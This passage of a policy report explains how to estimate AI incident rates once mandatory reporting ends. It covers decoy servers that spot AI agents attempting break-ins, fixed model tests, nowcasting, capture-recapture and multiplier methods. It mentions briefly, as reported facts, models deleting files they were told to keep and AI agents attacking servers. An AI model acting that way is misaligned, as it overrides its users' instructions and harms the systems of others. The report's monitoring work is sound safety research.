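Researchers can also measure AI activity directly. A *honeypot* is a decoy server with no legitimate users, so any attempt to break in comes from an attacker or a scanner. In 2024 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, put such servers online and set them to show each visitor questions that a simple script would ignore but a language model would probably answer. It also timed the answers, because people type more slowly than models write. In three months the servers recorded about eight million attempts to break in, and Palisade identified eight of them as possibly made by AI agents.

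That result is too old to describe the agents of 2026, but anyone could repeat the measurement on the same kind of server and compare the results. Decoys record visits within seconds and can be run without any company's consent. However, they measure attempts rather than harm, and they miss targeted attacks, since an agent that sets out to attack one hospital has no reason to visit a decoy.

Researchers can also run a fixed test, in which they give every new model the same tasks under the same conditions and count how often it misbehaves, for instance by deleting files it was told to keep. The number of recorded incidents depends on exposure, the incident rate and the reporting share, and researchers know two of these in a test. Exposure is the number of runs, and the reporting share is close to 100% as long as the researchers read every log. A change in results from one model to the next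 therefore reflects a change in the models, if there are enough runs. Three failures in 100 runs for one model and six in 100 for its successor could easily be chance, but a rise from 30 in 1,000 to 60 in 1,000 is unlikely to be.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues summarize why such tests cannot replace records of real use. The tasks are often simpler than real ones, some prompts push a model towards bad behaviour, and a test can show that a model can do something without showing how often it would. Users' posts show what kinds of failure occur in ordinary work, and researchers can then build a fixed test for each kind and track it.

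### The sources compared

| Source | Latest figure | Usual delay | Main bias | If AI reporting duties lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 148 new entries, May to July 2026 | Months, sometimes years | Newsworthy events and editors' interests | Continues, with donations and volunteers |
| OECD monitor | About 19,565 entries, 3 December 2026 | 1 to 4 days | Warnings and lawsuits mixed with harm | Continues |
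| Loss of Control Observatory | 306 incidents, July 2026 | Minutes to collect a post; monthly totals | Software developers on X | Continues while Britain funds it and X allows it |
| Victims of break-ins | No total | Days, if they notice | Skilled victims, noisy attacks | Continues under cybersecurity laws |
| UK government tests | 19 cases, July 2026 | Weeks | Difficult hacking tests | Continues with companies' consent |
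| OpenAI's published cases | 19 by mid-October 2026 | Months | The company selects them | Voluntary already |
| Developers' studies of standing conditions | 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, 2025 | Irregular | The company's definitions | Voluntary already |
| Court rulings on false citations | Several hundred by the end of 2025 | Weeks to months | Errors that an opponent checked | Continues |
| Waymo's liability claims | 11 claims in 25.3 million miles, 2024 | Months to years | Insured harms with a clear defendant | Continues if Waymo shares mileage |
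| Medical-device reports | About 950 AI devices studied, 2025 | Up to 30 days | Broken parts over slow decline | Continues under the FDA's own rule |
| Decoy servers | 8 possible AI agents in 8 million attempts, 2024 | Seconds | Untargeted attacks | Continues |

### When a proxy depends on the same law

Some sources that look independent draw on compulsory reports. Abraham and colleagues could calculate crash rates for driverless cars because California requires companies to report the miles their cars drive. If the state dropped that rule, newspapers would still cover crashes, but nobody outside the companies would know the mileage. System cards have a similar weakness, since California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish much of the information in them. If federal law overrode that requirement, companies might publish less.

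Journalists also rely on official filings. Suppose newspapers publish 40 stories a month about crashes of automated cars, and reporters found 24 of them by reading the federal crash reports. If the reports stopped, the number of stories would fall by 60%, to 16. An analyst who used press coverage as a substitute might conclude that the cars had become safer. The error would be especially hard to notice because both records would fall together and seem to confirm each other.

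The proxies also draw on one another. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify incidents, all of which come from the AI Incident Database. Abraham and colleagues describe how one of the database's blog posts called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and how the Guardian reported this four days later as the finding of a study. The OECD monitor collects news stories, so an article like the Guardian's could become a new entry there. Three rising counts may therefore rest on the same piece of evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute both runs its own tests and pays for the observatory, so a cut to its budget could end two of the sources in the table at once.

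Before mandatory reporting lapses, an authority can find out which other sources depend on it by tracing a sample of perhaps 50 incidents in each source back to the person who first recorded them. If many of the incidents were first recorded in a mandatory report, the source won't continue in its present form after the lapse. This check can't be done properly once the reports have stopped.

### When companies manage what officials watch

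Once regulators or investors watch a number, a company has a reason to improve the number itself, which it can do without lying. OpenAI uses software that searches for signs of distress to estimate how common it is among its users. Suppose the software finds 90% of cases one year, and engineers then adjust it to reduce false alarms, so it finds 70% the next. The published share would fall from 0.07% to about 0.054%, although just as many users were in distress. Outsiders could not tell this from a real improvement unless the company also ran the old software on the new conversations.

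A company can make each source less informative in a different way. It can train its next model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test. It can settle lawsuits confidentially, require customers to take disputes to private arbitration, or forbid business users to publish screenshots. It can also stop the activity that produces incidents, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity tests. That was a sensible precaution, but it would make a count of test incidents useless as a measure of how its models behave.

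The best protection is to watch sources that companies cannot easily influence, such as decoy servers and rulings on false citations, and to keep part of any fixed test secret. Officials can also ask companies to define each figure they report and, whenever a definition changes, to report under both the old and new definitions for a time. If a company's own numbers improve while sources outside its control show things getting worse, officials have a good reason to send in investigators.

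## Estimating incidents from incomplete records

Every source that would remain if mandatory reporting ended misses some incidents, and analysts can correct for part of what is missing. To turn a count into a rate of incidents per use, they have to estimate how much the AI systems are used and what share of incidents is reported. Each correction rests on an assumption, and analysts often cannot tell from the data when that assumption fails.

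### Correcting for delay

*Nowcasting* estimates how many recent incidents have yet to reach a record:

**expected final count = incidents recorded so far ÷ share usually recorded by this point**

Suppose a health agency has received 4 reports for a given day, and 40% of a day's reports have usually arrived by this point. It should expect 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10 reports in total. This example is from Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. According to *Nowcast-It*, actuaries used the method first, to estimate insurance claims that customers had not yet filed.

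The simple version assumes that delays stay the same. Suppose 40% of entries used to arrive by a given point, and 60% do after the database hires more editors. Then 4 entries imply a final count of about 7, but an analyst using the old share would expect 10. Delays also differ between groups. In German data on COVID-19 hospital admissions, reports took 3.7 days on average for children under five and 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59. When Johnson and colleagues applied the national delay pattern to the youngest group, their error score more than doubled. An analyst should therefore not use the delays of deepfake reports to correct a count of robotaxi crashes.

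Abraham and colleagues found that half of the deepfake cases since 2021 in the AI Incident Database reached the press within a day, and 97.7% within four months. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days, but the curve they fitted implies that half of the incidents surfaced within about 17 days. A small number of very late reports account for much of the average. They corrected only the last six months of the self-driving series for late reports, so the correction misses incidents that take years to surface.

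Even with stable delays, nowcasting estimates only what the record will eventually contain. It adds nothing for an incident that no journalist ever covers.

### Correcting for exposure

Dividing by exposure turns a count into a rate:

**rate = incidents ÷ exposure**

Companies testing self-driving cars in California drove 23.4 million miles in autonomous mode between December 2020 and November 2024. The AI Incident Database has 39 self-driving incidents from those months, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat over the period while the rate fell slightly, possibly by chance.

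The correction fails if the incident count and the mileage don't cover the same driving. Here the miles were driven in California, but some of the incidents happened in other states. If a hypothetical 13 of the 39 incidents happened outside California, the California rate would be 26 incidents ÷ 23.4 million miles, or 1.1 per million miles, a third lower than the rate based on all 39.

Chatbots and AI agents have no equivalent of a car's odometer, which measures how much the car is used. To estimate the number of conversations about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues had to combine ChatGPT's weekly users, its share of web traffic to AI services, and the share of its users who live in the United States. They rank estimates by the strength of the evidence, from direct measurement down to expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or experts cannot agree, they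 give no estimate. They could not determine a trend for two other cases, cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and most failed attempts go unreported. For fraud with cloned voices, the researchers could count only the people criminals might target, which is weak evidence of how many were targeted.

### Correcting for media attention

Newspapers cover more incidents when the public is interested in AI. An analyst can estimate that effect by comparing months of high and low interest, and then remove it:

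**adjusted count = recorded count ÷ (effect of attention)**

Abraham and colleagues measured interest in deepfakes by Google searches for the word. In months when searches were one standard deviation above average, the database had 1.88 times as many incidents, after adjusting for time and the spread of deepfake software. Correcting for that level of interest would reduce 15 recorded incidents in a month to about 8 (15 ÷ 1.88). But the effect was not statistically significant, so the true factor could be close to 1.

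A deeper problem is that harm can cause attention. Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift caused a surge in searches in January 2024. An analyst who divides by attention in such a month removes some of the harm from the estimate along with the publicity.

The number of press reports attached to each incident is a poor substitute for searches. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that one prolific contributor often submits many reports about a single incident, so the number partly reflects how much effort that person puts in.

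News coverage of each incident may also decline as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says this growing underreporting probably outweighs the extra coverage that public interest brings. A correction based on searches would miss the underreporting, because people can keep searching for a subject after newspapers stop covering each new case.

### Correcting for a change of definition

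If somebody has applied both the old and the new counting rules to the same events, an analyst can convert old counts:

**comparable old count = old count × (count under new rules ÷ count under old rules)**

In the earlier example of NHTSA's crash reports, the factor was 85 ÷ 120, or 0.71. This factor gives misleading results if the mix of crashes changes. Suppose there are again 100 crashes a year later, but minor bumps that no longer count have fallen from 15 to 5. The new rules yield 95 reports. That looks like a 12% rise from the converted figure of 85, although the number of crashes has not changed. A separate factor for each type of crash would avoid the error.

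Without an overlap, software can search the series for *changepoints*, dates when its average level shifts. A penalty for each added date keeps the software from treating every noisy month as a change. This method can identify when the series shifted, but not whether the cause was a change in the rules or in the cars.

### Estimating incidents that nobody recorded

*Capture–recapture* estimates how many incidents do not appear on any list. Biologists devised it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. The larger that share, the fewer fish the first catch is likely to have missed.

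Two lists of incidents can play the part of the two catches. In this invented example, list A has 40 incidents, list B has 30, and 12 are on both. List B therefore contains 12 of A's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it contains 30% of all incidents too, its 30 entries imply a total of 100:

**total = (incidents on A × incidents on B) ÷ incidents on both = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100**

The lists together name 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) traces this formula to work published in 1896 and 1930, and develops a more elaborate version to estimate deaths in Gaza.

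The simple formula tends to overestimate when few incidents are on both lists. Chapman's version adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end, which gives (41 × 31 ÷ 13) − 1, or about 97. The usual margin of error runs from about 65 to 129, so lists this short give only a rough idea of the total, even when every assumption holds.

Analysts also have to recognize when two entries describe the same event. If they miss 3 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. Matching entries is hard in press databases. In the OECD monitor, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 about chatbots and self-harm in the United States. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three separate cases remained.

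### Why shared newspapers make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. Two lists compiled from the same newspapers break this assumption.

Suppose there are 200 incidents and newspapers report 50 of them. List A includes 40 of those 50, and list B includes 30. Even if the editors choose independently, so that the lists share about 40 × 30 ÷ 50 = 24 incidents, the formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. That is the number of incidents the newspapers covered, a quarter of the true total, because the 150 they didn't report could not appear on either list.

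Public databases of AI incidents can miss the same harms because they rely on similar sources. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines incidents involving children in three public collections, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, and notes that all three depend mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. Harm that builds up slowly, such as a child's dependence on a chatbot, rarely produces an event they could list. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that press-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

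Severity causes a similar error, because both lists are likely to include a death and miss a minor fault. In another invented example, each list contains 80% of severe incidents but only 10% of minor ones.

| | Actual | List A | List B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 25 |
| Minor | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 200 |
| All together | 225 | 40 | 40 | 18 | 89 |

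Estimating each group separately gives the right answer, while pooling them misses more than half of the incidents. The same pattern appears in news data. *No News Is Good News* (Hendrix and Salehyan, 2015) compared two news agencies' reports of conflict in Africa and estimated that together they covered about 76% of events. Deadly and large events were much more likely to appear in both agencies' reports.

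### What happened with police killings

American researchers have applied the method to deaths caused by police, and their results show how much the choice of lists matters. In *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) matched official death certificates for 2015 with a list that the Guardian newspaper had compiled from news stories. They first removed the 60 of the Guardian's 1,146 cases that did not fit the official definition.

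The Guardian's list had 599 deaths that the certificates missed, the certificates had 36 that the Guardian missed, and 487 were in both. If the two lists were independent, about 44 deaths (599 × 36 ÷ 487) were on neither, for a total of 1,166. By this estimate, the press list contained 93% of the deaths and the official one 45%. Allowing for some dependence between the lists raised the total only to 1,233, because the press had missed so few.

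An earlier federal estimate was much less reliable. It used two lists covering eight years between 2003 and 2011, with 1,681 killings on both, and estimated a total of 7,427. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, argued that the lists were probably dependent. In 26 states, one list found its cases only through the media, and killings that journalists covered were probably also more likely to appear on the other list.

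An analyst cannot estimate the dependence between two lists from those lists alone, because they provide only three counts (on A only, on B only, on both) for four unknowns. Three lists provide seven counts, enough to measure the dependence between each pair. Lum and Ball therefore measured it in data on killings from five countries, including Colombia and Kosovo, where they had three or more lists, and applied those values to the American data. The estimated total rose to about 10,000 killings, nearly half of which were on neither list.

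The correction multiplies the estimate of unrecorded incidents by about 2.4. In the first invented example, the 42 missing incidents would become about 100, and the total would become about 160. Nobody has measured the dependence between AI incident lists, so the right multiplier for them could be larger or smaller.

A simpler remedy is to merge dependent lists before estimating. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* did this with two official registers that relied on each other, and compared the merged list with church records. For AI, an analyst could merge the press databases into one list and compare it with break-ins that victims reported under cybersecurity laws. Some dependence would remain if journalists learned of break-ins from the victims. A third list would help to detect this dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases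 in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three lists, though only one of the studies it reviewed did.

### The self-driving test

Abraham and colleagues tested how much corrections can improve an incident record based on press reports. They compared 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, covered by 565 press reports between July 2014 and February 2025, with California's mandatory collision reports, which provide a good official count.

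The aim was to place each kind of incident in one of six phases, as health officials do for epidemics, so that governments could match their response to it. Software assigned each month a phase based on how far the number of incidents was from its average and whether it was rising.

| Phase | Meaning | Share of months, self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident | 57% |
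| Rare occurrence | Isolated incidents at a low rate | 0% |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | 13% |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A high, steady rate that controls have not reduced | 10% |
| Endemic, mitigated | A steady but lower rate, with less severe harm | 20% |
| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild incidents, because controls work | 0% |

The press record matched company reports poorly. From January 2019, it contained 0 to 4 incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month. The software sorted both series into phases, which matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The study counts 85 months in a period that has only 74, so these percentages may be slightly off. Slow reporting did not explain the mismatch, since shifting the press series by two months raised the correlation only from 0.12 to 0.20.

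The software found five changepoints in the official series and three in the press series, and only two dates matched. The press record did not show the withdrawal of Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended its service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's official collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the press record rose slightly in the following months because journalists were writing about the accident.

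The phases also depended on arbitrary settings. A small change in the threshold for a "high" rate moved 26 of the 128 months from one endemic phase to the other.

The researchers then reasoned from the press record as an expert might. They set aside Tesla's cars, because a human driver supervises them, and focused on California, where most self-driving cars operated. They assumed that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on how many cars are on the road. In the reports, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They argue that a panel of specialists could do the same without official data.

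The argument is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the preceding comparison because the researchers were not an independent panel and had already seen the official figures. A real test would give outside experts only the press record and check their answers against California's reports.

### The deepfake case

Nobody keeps an official count of deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues could only test whether their corrected series gave a stable answer. They used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To correct for reporting delay, they raised the counts for the last four months, by up to a factor of five for the latest month. They used Google searches to correct for media attention. To correct for exposure, they counted the stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, had given to eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every two years.

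The corrected series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Raw counts did not surge until 2023. Other settings moved the date of the jump by up to six months without changing the overall pattern.

GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure because they show how popular a program is with software developers, and many people make deepfakes with commercial apps. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. But stars had grown so fast that, in a more detailed version of the analysis, the software wrongly labelled those months "rare, mitigated".

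The software's six-phase rules classed the whole period since March 2022 as "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because no measure had demonstrably reduced the harm. Three forecasting models, run on the same data, predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

These results explain why they want panels of experts to decide on the phase, with the models as one source of evidence. A panel also knows whether anyone can act. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended its tests within days. No company can recall deepfake software that anonymous users have already copied, so the same phase calls for a different response. Panels can be inconsistent, since the officials who tested the health regulations' four questions often disagreed about borderline events. A panel should at least publish its reasons, so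 that the next one can apply the same standard.

### The multiplier method

While a reporting duty is in force, an analyst can measure how many incidents a proxy misses, and then use that ratio after the duty ends:

**multiplier = actual incidents ÷ incidents in the proxy record**

**later estimate = later proxy count × multiplier**

The multiplier is the inverse of the reporting share. Suppose that in the last year of mandatory reporting there are 120 incidents and newspapers cover 30 of them, so the multiplier is 4. The next year, after the requirement ends, newspapers cover 20 incidents. The estimate is then 80 incidents, a third fewer than the year before.

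This works only if newspapers still cover a quarter of all incidents. If that share has changed, the same 20 stories can reflect a very different number of incidents.

| Share that newspapers now cover | Actual incidents | Estimate with the old multiplier | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 80 | 60% too high |
| 25% | 80 | 80 | None |
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 20% too low |
| 16% | 125 | 80 | 36% too low |

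In the last row, incidents have risen by 4% since the reporting duty ended, but the analyst reports that they fell by a third. Drift like this is likely for AI incidents because editors lose interest in familiar harms and companies keep changing what they detect and disclose.

A proxy that covers most incidents is much safer, because the same drop in its share causes a smaller error. If the share falls from 90% to 85%, a multiplier based on the old share gives an estimate about 6% too low. If the share falls from 10% to 5%, the estimate is half the true figure.

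Multipliers also vary by place. In the police study, the national multiplier for death certificates was 1 ÷ 0.449, or 2.2. Washington state's certificates had correctly recorded 82% of the deaths that Feldman and colleagues could match, so using the national multiplier there would overstate the state's total by more than 80%. Oklahoma's certificates had recorded none, so any multiplier would still give a total of zero.

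If mandatory reporting continues in some places, analysts can use it to detect changes in press coverage. For example, if the federal crash order ends in April 2028, California's own collision reports could continue, and researchers could check each year what share of those crashes the press still covers. A change in that share would suggest that the national multiplier may no longer be accurate, but would not give a precise correction.

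Analysts can sometimes estimate trends more reliably than totals. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a constant bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods measured the same way. An analyst who doesn't know the multiplier can still report a rise or fall, but needs evidence that the share of incidents reported has been stable.

### What to do before a duty ends

An authority that expects its reporting duty to lapse can measure all of these quantities while the compulsory reports still arrive. CDC had more than two years of overlapping COVID-19 records. A reasonable procedure for AI incidents would have five steps:

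1. Fix one definition of an incident, and record for each one both the date it happened and the date it entered each record.
2. Merge the press databases into one list, remove duplicates, and match the remaining entries to the compulsory reports.
3. Calculate the delay pattern, the overlap and the multiplier separately for each type and severity of incident.
4. Use those figures to predict the compulsory count for the last few months from the proxies alone, and publish the size of the error.
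5. Publish the matched data, so that others can recalculate the figures under a new definition.

The length of the overlap depends on the delays. By default, Johnson and colleagues use data covering three times the longest usual delay, half to learn the delay pattern and half to measure the error in past estimates. With the windows Abraham and colleagues chose, the overlap would be about a year for deepfakes and 18 months for self-driving cars.

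The length of the overlap needed also depends on the number of incidents. If newspapers cover 30 of 120 incidents, the true share could easily be anywhere from 17% to 33%, and the multiplier anywhere from 3 to 6. If they cover 300 of 1,200, the multiplier would be between about 3.6 and 4.4. An authority that receives few reports a month therefore needs a longer overlap than the delays alone would require.

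| Series to run beside the compulsory reports | How long | Statement it can support after the duty ends |
|---|---|---|
| Press databases, merged | Three times the longest usual delay | The total probably lay between two stated figures, while checks show a stable press share |
| Victims' reports under cybersecurity laws, with a question about AI | At least a year | At least this many break-ins involved an AI agent |
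| Exposure, such as miles or conversations | Throughout, and without a break afterwards | Incidents per mile or per conversation rose or fell, if the press share was stable |
| Fixed tests of AI models | Every model released during the overlap | The new model misbehaves more often than the last one on the same tasks |
| Counts under the old and new rules, if the duty is only narrowed | At least three months, and several hundred incidents | Counts before and after the change are comparable within each category |

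The exposure series needs its own legal basis, so that it does not end on the same day as the incident reports.

The procedure suits crashes and break-ins, which are numerous enough to count. It cannot yet work for the critical safety incidents that the American state laws cover, because developers may file only a few reports a year, or none. If those laws' reporting duties lapsed, officials would have no ratio to carry forward, and nobody could estimate a trend. Mengesha and colleagues treat that result as a valid finding and a reason to collect better data.
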